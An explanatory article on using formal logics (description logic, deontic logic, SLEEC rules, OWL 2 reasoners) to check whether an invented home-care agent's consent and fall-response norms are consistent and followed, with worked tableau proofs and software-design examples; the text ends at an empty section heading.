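# Formal specification languages for checking an autonomous agent's constraints

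## What does it mean to check an agent's constraints?

An autonomous agent is a computer system that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. The people who build or regulate such agents put constraints on them. Constraints written in everyday English are hard for software to test. Words like "outsider" can be interpreted in different ways, and two sensible rules can conflict in a case that nobody anticipated. Formal specification languages are notations in which every expression has a precise meaning. If engineers use such a language to write the constraints and describe what the agent does, a program can check whether the constraints are consistent with one another and whether the agent follows them.

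The check uses two kinds of statement, norms and declared behaviours. A norm states that an action or a state is obligatory, prohibited or permitted under given conditions. A declared behaviour is a formal description of what the agent does or may do, which its builders supply before the check. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) defines verification as showing that an implemented system is correct with respect to its original specification. This definition takes the specification as given, so a system that is correct by this definition will reproduce any errors in its specification.

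### The home-care agent

Take an invented agent that looks after one elderly person at home. It has a camera that detects falls and a phone line, and it may contact people outside the home, such as relatives, a doctor or emergency support. It has two norms:

- The consent norm: the agent must not contact an outsider without the user's consent.
- The fall norm: after a fall, the agent must call emergency support.

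Emergency support is outside the home, so calling it counts as contacting an outsider.

ALMI, a real prototype of a mobile robot with an arm, comes close to this. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) expresses the robot's norms in SLEEC, a small formal language named after the initials of the five adjectives in the title. Each SLEEC rule has a trigger, a response and optional "unless" clauses. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user does not assent, in which case the robot is temporarily forbidden to call.

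"Checking the constraints" of an agent like this can mean any of four things:

1. Can all the norms hold together?
2. Does the declared behaviour fit the norms?
3. Did the actual behaviour fit the norms?
4. Are these the right norms?

An engineer checking an agent's constraints wants to know whether the agent can keep all its norms in every situation it may meet. Consistency in the logician's sense is weaker, because it requires only one possible situation in which all the norms hold together. The home-care agent's norms are consistent in this sense, since both hold on a day when nobody falls and the agent phones nobody. But if the user falls and refuses a call, the agent has to break one of them. Calinescu and colleagues therefore count two rules as conflicting when no implementation of the agent could always obey both. ALMI's rules contain such a pair. One forbids emergency calls for a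 few minutes if a user has fallen and withholds assent, and the other requires a call within two minutes if a smoke alarm sounds during that period.

Suppose the people who wrote the home-care norms add an exception that lets the agent call emergency support without consent after a fall. The agent can now keep both norms whatever happens. Its builders then submit a declared behaviour in which the agent calls emergency support and texts the user's daughter when the camera reports a fall. This design breaks one of the norms, because the daughter is an outsider whom the exception does not cover, and the user may never have agreed to the text. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a candidate ALMI design that lets the robot finish its current task before it turns to an emergency. Their verification tool produces a counterexample trace, a time-ordered record of events, in which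 five clock ticks pass between the fall and the call, although the rule allows four minutes.

Without the text to the daughter, the declared behaviour complies, provided that the camera reports every fall. If the user falls behind the sofa, out of view, the agent calls nobody. The norm is about falls and the declaration is about camera reports, so a check that compares the two documents has to assume that reports match falls. A faulty design can also comply in practice. On an evening without a fall, the design with the text message keeps every norm because the occasion for breaking one never comes up, so a log without violations is weak evidence that the design is sound.

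Checking an agent against a set of norms shows only how it behaves in the situations those norms cover. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a humanoid care robot for diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre, where nine SLEEC rules constrain its operation. The rules do not cover severe physical problems, which are left to the robot's ordinary mission logic. Perfect compliance with the rules therefore would not show how the robot responds when a patient collapses.

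The norms themselves can also be flawed. If the home-care user loses consciousness in an armchair, the exception for falls does not apply and the user cannot consent. The agent therefore contacts nobody, yet it complies with both norms. Calinescu and colleagues find the same gap in ALMI's rules: an unresponsive person on the floor gives no assent, so the "unless" clause forbids the call. They limit the ban to users who respond, so the robot needs a new ability to detect whether someone is responsive. An automated tool can flag the problem only because somebody has also written down the robot's purpose, which the tool can compare with the rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives SLEEC rules a logical form that standard reasoning software can process, still calls an ethical review of the entire system essential.

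A norm can also be stated correctly in English but mistranslated into the formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents that use a large language model to choose their actions, and divides the field into specification, verification and enforcement. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. One benchmark is weak evidence for a general rate, but any verifier given a mistranslated norm will check the wrong thing and may well report success.

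### What a reasoner works out

A reasoner is a program that draws conclusions from formal statements. To see what it does, shrink the home-care agent to three yes-or-no facts: the user has fallen (F), the user has consented to a call (C), the agent calls emergency support (E). Ignore the order of events, go back to the norms without the exception, and read each one as a plain description of a world where the agent keeps it:

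- E → C (if the agent calls, the user has consented)
- F → E (if the user has fallen, the agent calls)

Three facts, each either true or false, allow eight situations. A model of the norms is a situation in which every norm is true. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) describes a model as an abstraction of a state of the world. Four of the eight situations are models. In two of them, nobody has fallen and the agent makes no call, whether or not the user has consented. In the other two, the user has consented and the agent calls, whether or not anyone has fallen.

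A set of statements is satisfiable, or consistent, if it has at least one model. The two norms are satisfiable together, but adding the facts that the user has fallen and has not consented leaves the set with no model.

The norms entail a statement if it is true in all of their models. Here they entail F → C, meaning that a user who has fallen has consented. Nobody intended this, since a fall does not produce consent. The entailment is another form of the conflict between the norms, because they have no model in which a fallen user refuses. Odd entailments can help people find errors. Glimm and Kazakov note in *Classical Algorithms for Reasoning and Explanation in Description Logics* that a wrong conclusion is sometimes easier to spot than the faulty statement behind it. They add that a person has to spot it because software has no access to what the words mean, and so cannot detect modelling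 errors in general.

An inconsistent set of statements has no models, so any statement is true in every one of them. As Krötzsch and colleagues put it, an inconsistent ontology (a file of formal statements about some domain) entails every axiom. If both norms are loaded together with a record of a fall and a refusal, the reasoner will confirm that the home-care agent complied, but it will also confirm that the agent called and that it didn't. A consistency check therefore has to come before any compliance check that relies on entailment.

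Glimm and Kazakov call a reasoning algorithm sound if every answer it returns is correct, and complete if it returns every correct answer. A sound conflict-finder therefore never reports a clash when a user falls and consents, because there is none, while a complete one always reports the clash when a user falls and refuses. What these terms mean for a given tool depends on what it counts as an answer. Missing a violation makes a tool incomplete if its answers are violations, but unsound if its answers are certificates that a design is safe. Readers of a tool's documentation therefore need to know which kind of answer "sound" refers to.

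Systems for description logic, a family of logics about classes, relations and individuals, are usually sound and complete, according to *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016). But for agents that run on language models, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is sound and complete while also scaling up, keeping the intended meaning and leaving the agent useful.

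A problem is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right answer. With three yes-or-no facts, a program can check all eight situations one by one. But a language may also describe individuals and their relations, such as the user's contacts, their relatives, and the people those relatives may tell. Krötzsch and colleagues point out that there are then infinitely many possible situations, some of them infinitely large, so no program can check them all. Sometimes a cleverer procedure exists, but for some combinations of language features, logicians can prove that none does. An engineer who uses a language with such a combination to ask whether the home-care agent could ever make a call without consent may wait indefinitely, with no general way to tell whether the program will ever answer. Most description logics are fragments of first-order logic, a general-purpose logic that is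 undecidable, and their designers restrict them to keep the basic questions decidable.

### How long the answer takes

A decidable question can still take longer than anyone will wait. Suppose that a machine tests a billion situations per second. With 30 yes-or-no facts it gets through every combination in about a second. With 60 it needs some 36 years. Complexity classes sort problems by how time or memory grows with the size of the input, in the worst case:

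- PTIME, or polynomial time: the wait grows as a fixed power of the input size. If that power is three, doubling the rule file makes the wait eight times as long. Problems in this class are called tractable, and an engineer can usually afford to repeat the check after each edit.
- NP: a "yes" has a short proof that a machine can verify quickly. "Is there a situation in which all these norms hold?" is such a question when the norms are about yes-or-no facts, because the situation itself is the proof. Finding it can take exponential time with every method known so far.
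- coNP: a "no" has a short proof. "Does this design respect consent in every situation?" fails on a single unconsented call, while a "yes" may take the full search.
- PSPACE: memory use stays polynomial, but the wait may be exponential, and neither answer need have a short proof.
- EXPTIME: the wait may grow exponentially, and for the hardest problems in the class mathematicians have proved that no polynomial method exists. For NP and PSPACE they only suspect it.
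- NEXPTIME: a "yes" has a proof that a machine can check, but the proof itself may be exponentially long.
- 2EXPTIME and its nondeterministic counterpart N2EXPTIME: the exponent is itself exponential. If the number of steps is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the machine above needs about four seconds for n = 5 and about 585 years for n = 6.

A problem is "complete" for a class when it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. This meaning is unrelated to the completeness of an algorithm.

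These are worst cases, and the worst case may be rare. Glimm and Kazakov place standard reasoning in SROIQ, the description logic behind the web ontology language OWL 2, in nondeterministic doubly exponential time. They also report that tableau algorithms, which try to build a model step by step, remain among the fastest description logic reasoners despite their high complexity, thanks to two decades of optimisation. Whether that is fast enough depends on when the check runs. An engineer who runs a check overnight can tolerate it never finishing on an occasional input, but that isn't acceptable for a check that has to finish between a fall and an emergency call.

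### Four families of languages

The fall norm involves what counts as a fall and as emergency support, the obligation to call, the requirement that the call come after the fall, and, though unstated, what the call achieves. Logicians have developed separate families of languages for these elements.

| Family | What it describes | A statement about the home-care agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description logics | Classes, and the relations between their members | Every call to emergency support is a contact with an outsider |
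| Deontic logics | Obligations, permissions and prohibitions | The agent ought to call emergency support |
| Temporal logics | Traces: what happens before, after, always or eventually | A call follows every fall |
| Action languages and logic programs | When an action is possible and what it changes | Once the agent has called, emergency support knows of the fall |

*Fast Compliance Checking with General Vocabularies* (2020) is an example of compliance work in description logic, where a central problem is subsumption, which means deciding whether the recorded statements imply that every member of one class is also a member of another. Deontic logic dates from the 1950s, and Mascardi and colleagues describe it as a logic for reasoning about ideal as well as actual behaviour. Their main example of an action language is the situation calculus, in which each action leads from one situation to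 a successor. The programming language Golog builds whole agent programs from such actions. Temporal logic dominates the recent work on language-model agents, where Dantas and colleagues treat a plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property as a temporal formula about the trace the plan produces.

Practical rule languages span these families. A SLEEC rule combines an obligation with a trigger, a deadline and exceptions, and its users translate it into whatever logic their tools accept. The tools that Calinescu and colleagues describe use a timed process algebra (a notation for interacting processes) for one kind of check and an extension of first-order logic for another. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* uses logic programming or SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a combination of true-or-false values that satisfies a formula.

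## How does a description logic express norms and declared behaviour?

Description logics grew out of the semantic networks and frame systems that researchers built from the 1960s onwards to store knowledge in computers. Nobody had defined exactly what those diagrams meant. *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation* (Tobies, 2001) presents description logics as the answer to this problem, because they define meaning in terms of sets. Two engineers who disagree about what a norm covers can settle the question by working out which members its set contains.

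A description logic uses three kinds of name, as Lima, Costa and Moreno (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia*. Individuals are particular things, such as the home-care user Maria, her daughter Anna, or one phone call. Classes are sets of individuals, such as Contact or Outsider. Relations link one individual to another; for example, *target* might link a phone call to the person it reaches. Logicians usually call classes "concepts" and relations "roles".

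### The language ALC

ALC is the usual starting point. Le Duc (2021), in *Category-theoretical Semantics of the Description Logic ALC (extended version)*, describes it as the smallest description logic that has relations and also allows "not" in front of any class. An engineer builds complex classes from simple ones with these expressions, where C and D are classes and r is a relation:

| Expression | Reading | Members |
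|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | anything | every individual |
| ⊥ | nothing | no individual |
| ¬C | not C | every individual outside C |
| C ⊓ D | C and D | individuals in both classes |
| C ⊔ D | C or D | individuals in at least one of the classes |
| ∃r.C | some r is a C | individuals with an r-link to at least one member of C |
| ∀r.C | every r is a C | individuals whose r-links, if any, all lead to members of C |

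The exact definition uses an interpretation I, which is one possible situation. It consists of a non-empty set Δ, the domain, and an assignment of meanings. Each individual name gets an element of Δ, each class name C gets a subset Cᴵ of Δ, and each relation name r gets a set rᴵ of ordered pairs from Δ. The meanings of complex classes follow from these. For example:

- (C ⊓ D)ᴵ = Cᴵ ∩ Dᴵ
- (∃r.C)ᴵ = {x ∈ Δ : there is a y with (x, y) ∈ rᴵ and y ∈ Cᴵ}
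- (∀r.C)ᴵ = {x ∈ Δ : for every y, if (x, y) ∈ rᴵ then y ∈ Cᴵ}

An example situation has five individuals: maria, anna, support (the emergency service), call1 and text1. The two contacts are call1, whose target is support, and text1, whose target is anna. Both targets are outsiders. Maria, the only user, consented to call1 but not to text1. Then ∃target.Outsider contains call1 and text1, while ∃consentedBy.User contains only call1. The class ¬∃consentedBy.User contains every individual except call1. It therefore includes maria, anna and support as well as text1, because no user "consented to" them either. A negated class always contains the rest of the domain, so a norm about unconsented contacts has to mention Contact explicitly.

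The "only" restriction ∀r.C includes every individual with no r-links, since such an individual has no link that could lead outside C. Lima and colleagues give the example of people who directed only certain films, a class that includes everyone who never directed anything. In the home-care situation, ∀target.Outsider contains Maria, who isn't a message and has no target.

### Writing down the consent norm

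A general statement in a description logic has the form C ⊑ D, meaning that every member of C is a member of D. It is true in an interpretation if Cᴵ ⊆ Dᴵ. The consent norm becomes:

Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider ⊓ ¬∃consentedBy.User ⊑ Prohibited

In English, any contact that reaches at least one outsider without any user's consent is a prohibited action. In the five-individual situation, only text1 meets all the conditions on the left, so the norm is true if text1 is in Prohibited and false otherwise.

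Replacing ∃target.Outsider with ∀target.Outsider would make the norm prohibit only messages whose targets are all outsiders. Suppose the agent sends one message to Anna and to Maria herself. Maria is not an outsider, so the altered norm wouldn't prohibit the message. An agent could therefore avoid the consent norm by copying Maria on every message.

Description logic notation has no variables. Lima and colleagues show how to translate it into first-order logic, which does have them, and the translation exposes a limit of this formalisation:

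∀x (Contact(x) ∧ ∃y (target(x, y) ∧ Outsider(y)) ∧ ¬∃z (consentedBy(x, z) ∧ User(z)) → Prohibited(x))

Nothing in the formula connects y, the recipient, to z, the person who consents. If the agent sends one message to Anna and a neighbour, and Maria agreed only to Anna, the message still has a consentedBy link, so the prohibition doesn't apply. The simplest repair is to treat each delivery to one recipient as a separate contact with its own consent. If consent were attached to the recipient instead, with ∃target.(Outsider ⊓ ¬∃approvedBy.User), Maria's agreement to one text would cover every later text to the same recipient.

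"Prohibited" is also just a class name. The norm puts certain actions in that class but doesn't make them impossible. This differs from the yes-or-no version of the norms, E → C and F → E, which described only worlds where the agent complies. If the engineer had written ⊥ instead of Prohibited, an unconsented text in the agent's log would make the ontology inconsistent, and an inconsistent ontology entails everything. With the class, the ontology can describe an agent that violates the norms, and a reasoner can identify which actions violated them. The class cannot express that the agent ought to have done something it never did, which is one reason logicians treat obligation as a special operator.

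### Actions, facts and declared behaviour

Norms and definitions go into the TBox, the terminological part of an ontology, which holds general statements. The ABox, or assertional part, holds facts about named individuals. An entry in the home-care agent's log might produce these four facts:

- text1 : Contact
- (text1, anna) : target
- anna : Outsider
- text1 : ¬∃consentedBy.User

Together with the consent norm, these four facts entail text1 : Prohibited, and all four are necessary. A log that lacks an entry for consent does not supply the fourth fact, because a description logic does not treat missing information as false.

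This works because the ontology treats each action as an individual, with its recipient, its consent and anything else that matters attached by relations. A declared behaviour can then be a class of actions, containing everything the agent might do under that declaration. Take the design in which the agent texts Maria's daughter after a fall:

- FallText ⊑ Contact ⊓ ∃target.Daughter
- Daughter ⊑ Outsider

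A design with this behaviour can break the consent norm if the class FallText ⊓ ¬∃consentedBy.User can have members. It can, since nothing in the declaration requires consent, and the ontology entails that any such member is prohibited. The builders might respond by declaring that the agent always gets consent before it texts:

- ConsentedText ⊑ FallText ⊓ ∃consentedBy.User

They would now like the reasoner to confirm ConsentedText ⊑ ¬Prohibited. It will not. The consent norm gives one sufficient reason for an action to be prohibited and leaves open that there are others, so in some interpretations a consented text is prohibited for a reason nobody wrote down. To get the confirmation, the engineer has to replace ⊑ with ≡, which means that the two classes have exactly the same members:

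Prohibited ≡ Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider ⊓ ¬∃consentedBy.User

This amounts to claiming that the consent norm is the agent's only prohibition. If there are others, the right-hand side has to list them all, joined by "or", and somebody has to update the list whenever the rules change. Finding violations therefore takes less information than certifying that there are none.

### What an engineer can ask

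Reasoners for description logics offer a handful of standard tasks, each of which answers a different question about the agent:

- Consistency: can the norms, the definitions and the recorded facts all be true together?
- Class satisfiability: can an action of this kind exist, given everything in the ontology? An engineer might ask this about fall responses without consent.
- Subsumption: is every action of this kind also an action of that kind? For example, does every fall text count as contact with an outsider?
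- Classification: how do all the named classes fit into one hierarchy? This computes every subsumption between them at once.
- Instance checking: does this particular action belong to this class? For example, was text1 prohibited? A related task, instance retrieval, lists every recorded action that must be a member.

Tobies illustrates instance checking with a family. The ABox records that Mary is a female parent and that Peter is a husband and Mary's child. The TBox requires every husband to be married to a human, and only to females. The reasoner can conclude that Mary has a daughter-in-law, even though the ABox contains no such person. Similarly, a reasoner can infer that an action targets an outsider without knowing who the outsider is.

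In a logic with full negation, all these tasks reduce to checking consistency, so a single procedure can handle them. A class C is satisfiable if the ontology remains consistent after the engineer adds a new individual a with the fact a : C. The subsumption C ⊑ D holds if C ⊓ ¬D is unsatisfiable, since a member of C ⊓ ¬D would be a counterexample. The ontology entails that text1 is prohibited if adding text1 : ¬Prohibited makes it inconsistent.

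### A proof by failed construction

To see a reasoner at work, give the home-care agent its fall norm as well. Let FallResponse be the class of contacts with emergency support that the agent makes because of a fall. The ontology then has four axioms, or basic statements:

- Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider ⊓ ¬∃consentedBy.User ⊑ Prohibited
- FallResponse ⊑ Obligatory
- FallResponse ⊑ Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider
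- Obligatory ⊓ Prohibited ⊑ ⊥

The last axiom is a modelling choice that rules out any action that is both obligatory and prohibited. Without it, the reasoner would classify a fall response made without consent as both and report no inconsistency.

A tableau algorithm checks whether a fall response without consent can exist by trying to construct one. It assumes that an individual x is such a response, then applies rules that add whatever must be true given the axioms. It looks for a clash, where some individual is in both a class and its negation. When the rules allow more than one option, the algorithm tries each. If every option leads to a clash, no such response can exist.

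The algorithm first moves negation inwards as far as it can. For example, it rewrites ¬∃consentedBy.User as ∀consentedBy.¬User, so "no user consented" becomes "everyone who consented is a non-user". An axiom C ⊑ D becomes the requirement that every individual be in ¬C ⊔ D. Le Duc uses the same form when translating axioms into category theory.

1. Assume x : FallResponse ⊓ ∀consentedBy.¬User. Both parts of an "and" must hold, so add x : FallResponse and x : ∀consentedBy.¬User.
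2. FallResponse ⊑ Obligatory gives x : Obligatory.
3. FallResponse ⊑ Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider gives x : Contact and x : ∃target.Outsider.
4. Because x needs a target that is an outsider, create a new individual y with (x, y) : target and y : Outsider.
5. The consent norm requires x to be in at least one of four classes: ¬Contact, ∀target.¬Outsider, ∃consentedBy.User or Prohibited. Try each in turn.
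   - x : ¬Contact clashes with x : Contact.
   - x : ∀target.¬Outsider forces y : ¬Outsider, which clashes with y : Outsider.
   - x : ∃consentedBy.User calls for a new individual z with (x, z) : consentedBy and z : User. But x : ∀consentedBy.¬User forces z : ¬User, another clash.
   - x : Prohibited survives until the algorithm applies Obligatory ⊓ Prohibited ⊑ ⊥, which requires x to be outside one of the two classes. It is in both, so either choice clashes.

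Every attempt has failed, so the class FallResponse ⊓ ¬∃consentedBy.User is unsatisfiable. (Steps 2 and 3 take a shortcut. Strictly, each also has an option in which x is not a fall response, but that clashes immediately.)

A failed proof is also useful. If we run the same procedure on FallResponse alone, the option x : ∃consentedBy.User no longer clashes, and the algorithm ends with a call x, an outsider y whom the call reaches, and a user z who consented. These three individuals form a small model of the ontology, which an engineer can read as an example of how the agent can respond to a fall while complying with both norms.

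Some ontologies would keep the algorithm creating individuals forever. Suppose an engineer adds Outsider ⊑ ∃tells.Outsider, meaning that every outsider tells some outsider. Then y needs someone to tell, that person needs someone to tell, and so on. Tableau algorithms for ALC prevent this by blocking, which means that they stop extending a chain when one earlier individual in it already has all the classes of the newest individual. The rest of the chain can repeat the earlier pattern, so the algorithm doesn't need to build it and always terminates.

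### A consistent ontology with an impossible class

The four axioms make an unconsented fall response impossible, but they are still consistent because at least one model satisfies them all. One such model contains a single call to emergency support, which Maria consented to. The call is obligatory and nothing is prohibited. A consistency check alone on these norms therefore returns "consistent" and misses the conflict.

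Checking that every named class is satisfiable doesn't find it either. FallResponse can have members, as can Contact, Obligatory and Prohibited. The impossible class is a combination of FallResponse and missing consent, and nobody has given that combination a name. Classification looks only at named classes, so the engineer has to define one:

UnconsentedFallResponse ≡ FallResponse ⊓ ¬∃consentedBy.User

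Now the reasoner will list UnconsentedFallResponse as unsatisfiable. Defining ConsentedAction ≡ ∃consentedBy.User would also expose the problem, because classification would place FallResponse beneath ConsentedAction. A reader should be suspicious of a hierarchy in which every response to a fall has consent. In either case, someone must first consider that consent might be missing after a fall, because the reasoner checks only the classes it is given.

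If nobody checks for the conflict beforehand, it comes to light when the case occurs. Suppose Maria falls and refuses help, but the agent calls anyway. Its log adds call7 : FallResponse and call7 : ¬∃consentedBy.User, which makes the ontology inconsistent. *Consistency of UML class, object and statechart diagrams using ontology reasoners* (Khan and Porres, 2014) explains that a single instance of an unsatisfiable class makes the whole ontology inconsistent. The reasoner's answers about call7 and every other action are then useless.

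This distinction is easy to miss because papers define "consistent" differently. Le Duc uses the standard sense. Khan and Porres use a stricter one, in which a software model is consistent only if it contains no unsatisfiable class. Under their definition, the home-care ontology is inconsistent if it includes UnconsentedFallResponse and consistent if it doesn't, although the norms are the same.

Repairing the conflict means editing the consent norm. It is tempting to leave the norm alone and add a new statement that emergency calls are not prohibited:

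- EmergencyCall ≡ FallResponse ⊓ ∀target.EmergencySupport
- EmergencyCall ⊑ ¬Prohibited

But in a description logic, a new axiom never cancels an old one. The original norm still makes every unconsented emergency call prohibited, the new axiom makes it not prohibited, and so such a call remains impossible. The exception has to go inside the norm:

Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider ⊓ ¬∃consentedBy.User ⊓ ¬EmergencyCall ⊑ Prohibited

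With this version, the tableau algorithm can build an unconsented fall response, a call whose only target is emergency support. If the ontology also states that Anna isn't emergency support, a message sent to both emergency support and Anna is not an EmergencyCall, so it still needs Maria's consent.

### From ALC to OWL 2

In practice engineers rarely write ALC by hand. They use OWL 2, for which editors and reasoners already exist. According to Lima and colleagues, an ontology in its variant OWL 2 DL is essentially a set of statements in SROIQ, a much larger logic that contains ALC. OWL also supports data types such as numbers and strings. In one of its standard notations, the original consent norm looks like this:

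```
SubClassOf(
  ObjectIntersectionOf(
    Contact
    ObjectSomeValuesFrom(target Outsider)
    ObjectComplementOf(
      ObjectSomeValuesFrom(consentedBy User)))
  Prohibited)
```

Several of SROIQ's extra features are useful for norms. A nominal is a class defined by listing its members, so ∃consentedBy.{maria} requires consent from Maria in particular. ALC's ∃consentedBy.User accepts consent from any user, so in a home with two residents it could wrongly let the agent disclose one person's fall with the other's permission. Number restrictions limit the number of links, so ≤2 target.Outsider describes actions that reach at most two outsiders. Inverse relations let an engineer follow a link backwards, for example from a person to all the messages that reached them.

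SROIQ also has an RBox, which holds statements about relations. One kind chains relations together:

target ∘ forwardsTo ⊑ target

Under this forwarding axiom, if a message reaches someone who forwards to a second person, the second person is also a target. A call to an answering service that passes everything on to Anna would then be a contact with Anna. But the axiom is a chain, and SROIQ allows counting only on "simple" relations, roughly those that no chain produces. An engineer who adds the axiom can therefore no longer write ≤2 target.Outsider.

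Restrictions like this keep the logic decidable, but they also limit what real projects can express. Khan and Porres wanted to state that one object can own another, that each object has at most one owner, and that no object owns itself, even indirectly. Ruling out indirect self-ownership requires a transitive relation, and limiting the number of owners requires counting. OWL 2 DL does not allow both on the same relation, so they moved transitivity into a separate rule language. More expressive features can also make reasoning much slower.

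### Finding design errors in web services and software models

Software engineers have used description logic to check a system's declared behaviour before building it. *Analyzing Consistency of Behavioral REST Web Service Interfaces* (Rauf, Khan and Porres, 2012) does this for REST services, which are web services that clients operate through a small fixed set of commands such as PUT and DELETE. In its example, the designers of a hotel booking service declare what data the service holds (bookings, rooms, payments, cancellations) and which states a booking can be in, such as unpaid, processing payment or cancelled. Each state has an invariant, a condition that is true exactly when the booking is in that state. For instance, while payment is being processed, a booking has one payment and that payment is waiting.

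The translation to OWL 2 turns every state into a class whose members are the bookings currently in that state. Since a state's invariant holds exactly when the state is active, the class is equivalent to the invariant. If one state lies within another, its class is a subclass of the outer state's class. For states that cannot be active together, an axiom specifies that their classes share no members. A reasoner then looks for unsatisfiable classes, which represent states that no booking can ever enter. Rauf and colleagues treat these as design errors, except in the rare case where a designer deliberately describes something impossible.

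A home-care agent could have such an error. Suppose its FallAlarm state has the invariant that a fall has occurred and no consent is on record. FallAlarm contains a Calling state, whose invariant requires an open line to an outsider and consent on record. An agent in Calling is also in FallAlarm, so consent would have to be both on record and not on record. Calling is therefore unsatisfiable, and a check before deployment would show that the agent can never place a call during a fall alarm.

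Khan and Porres extend the approach to designs in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for software. They write invariants in part of UML's constraint language, limited to attribute values, counts, "and" and "or", because the full language is undecidable. In their example, a system for reviewing and publishing articles, an article is in the Publish state if it has one review with the decision "accept", no withdrawal and one publication record.

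They then put two errors into the design. They changed the invariant of the rejected state to require a review that accepts the article. They also added to the accepted state the condition that the article has been withdrawn, which contradicts the invariant of the surrounding review state. The reasoner Pellet reported that the two altered states were unsatisfiable, along with two unaltered ones, under review and withdrawn. An engineer still has to trace such a report back to its cause, and Khan and Porres list automatic help with this as future work.

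The same tools can check facts as well as classes. In another of their examples, one diagram has object a1 owning b, and a second has a2 owning b. Each diagram is valid on its own, but when the researchers merge them, b has two owners. Pellet then reports that the ontology is inconsistent and names the offending object in its explanation. The contradiction comes from the particular individuals rather than from any class.

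This method can miss overlaps between states that are supposed to exclude each other. If two such states have the same invariant, both classes become unsatisfiable and the reasoner reports them. If the invariants only partly overlap, it reports nothing, because the axiom that the states share no members still allows models in which the overlapping cases never arise and each state has members of its own. The running system may still encounter one of those cases. Rauf and colleagues explain that if a booking in the hotel service satisfies the invariants of two states at once, the software can't determine which transition a payment command should trigger. To find partial overlaps, an engineer should check whether the two invariants can be true together before adding the axiom that keeps the states apart. The unconsented fall response had the same problem, since the dangerous combination had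 no name of its own.

Rauf and colleagues give no test sizes or reasoning times. Khan and Porres tested designs with between 10 and 2,000 elements on a desktop computer with 2 GB of memory, using two reasoners:

| | 10 elements | 500 elements | 2,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into OWL 2 | 0.08 s | 0.19 s | 0.53 s |
| Pellet, valid design | 2.2 s | 2.6 s | 3.8 s |
| Pellet, design with errors | 2.2 s | 2.7 s | 3.9 s |
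| HermiT, valid design | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 2.6 s |
| HermiT, design with errors | 0.7 s | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |

Pellet took less than twice as long on a design 200 times larger, so much of its time on the small designs was probably fixed overhead. At these speeds an engineer can rerun the check after every edit. The figures don't show how long it would take to check an agent's log, because these designs contained no individuals, which Khan and Porres give as the reason the time grew only linearly. The figures also don't show how many mistakes the method would catch in ordinary work, because the researchers planted the errors. There are probably many to catch, since a study by Wilke and Demuth, cited by Khan and Porres, found errors in 48.5% of the constraints that UML's own standards documents use to define well-formed diagrams.

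Neither translation covers the transitions between states. A reasoner can show that a booking could be in the cancelled state, or that the home-care agent could be in Calling, without showing that any sequence of events leads there. An agent might therefore wait for consent forever even if all of its states are satisfiable.

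## Why are obligations hard to write as ordinary logical statements?

The most direct way to put the consent norm into a description logic is to state it as a fact about contacts:

Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider ⊑ ∃consentedBy.User

An engineer who writes a norm as an ordinary axiom assumes that the agent kept it, even if the aim was to test whether it did. For example, the axiom "every contact with an outsider has a user's consent" leaves no room for a violation. If the log records that the agent texted Anna, an outsider, without consent, the ontology becomes inconsistent. If the log doesn't mention consent, the result is arguably worse, because the reasoner concludes that some user must have consented.

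Classifying the unconsented text as Prohibited avoids both problems, but a class name doesn't work like the English word it borrows. The axiom FallResponse ⊑ Obligatory makes every fall response obligatory, so if the agent calls emergency support five times after one fall, all five calls are obligatory, although the norm required only one. The class also can't include a call that the agent never makes. The engineer wants to say that the sentence "the agent calls emergency support" ought to be true, whether or not it is.

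### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic expresses obligation with an operator, O. If p is a sentence, Op means "it ought to be that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) names Georg Henrik von Wright as the central early figure, for work he published in 1951. The entry uses a tidied version of his system, called standard deontic logic, as its benchmark. In this system, p is forbidden if O¬p is true, and permitted if O¬p is false.

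The meaning of O is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For each world w, certain worlds are acceptable, and Op is true at w exactly when p is true in all of them. The world w need not be one of these acceptable worlds, so the logic can describe violations. Suppose Maria has fallen and the agent hasn't called. The agent calls in every acceptable world but not in the actual one, so O(call) and ¬call are both true without contradiction.

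The logic adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). Suppose it ought to be that if the agent calls, it gives the address. If it also ought to call, then it ought to give the address.
- Axiom D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if logic alone proves p, then Op. The Encyclopedia treats this rule as a technical convenience that few people defend for its own sake.

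Axiom D holds because every world has at least one acceptable world. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would be true in that acceptable world, which is impossible.

Together, K and necessitation imply that if p entails q, then Op entails Oq, which has some strange results. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Ross's paradox, in which a duty to mail a letter entails a duty to mail it or burn it. This is fairly harmless, since someone who burns the letter still breaks the duty to mail it, but a tool that counts fulfilled duties shouldn't count derived ones like this. The same entry describes the Good Samaritan paradox, in which "it ought to be that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him" entails that Smith ought to have been robbed. Likewise, "it ought to be that Maria has fallen and the agent helps her" entails that Maria ought to have fallen.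 An engineer can avoid this by moving the fall outside the operator and writing fallen → O(help).

### Chisholm's paradox

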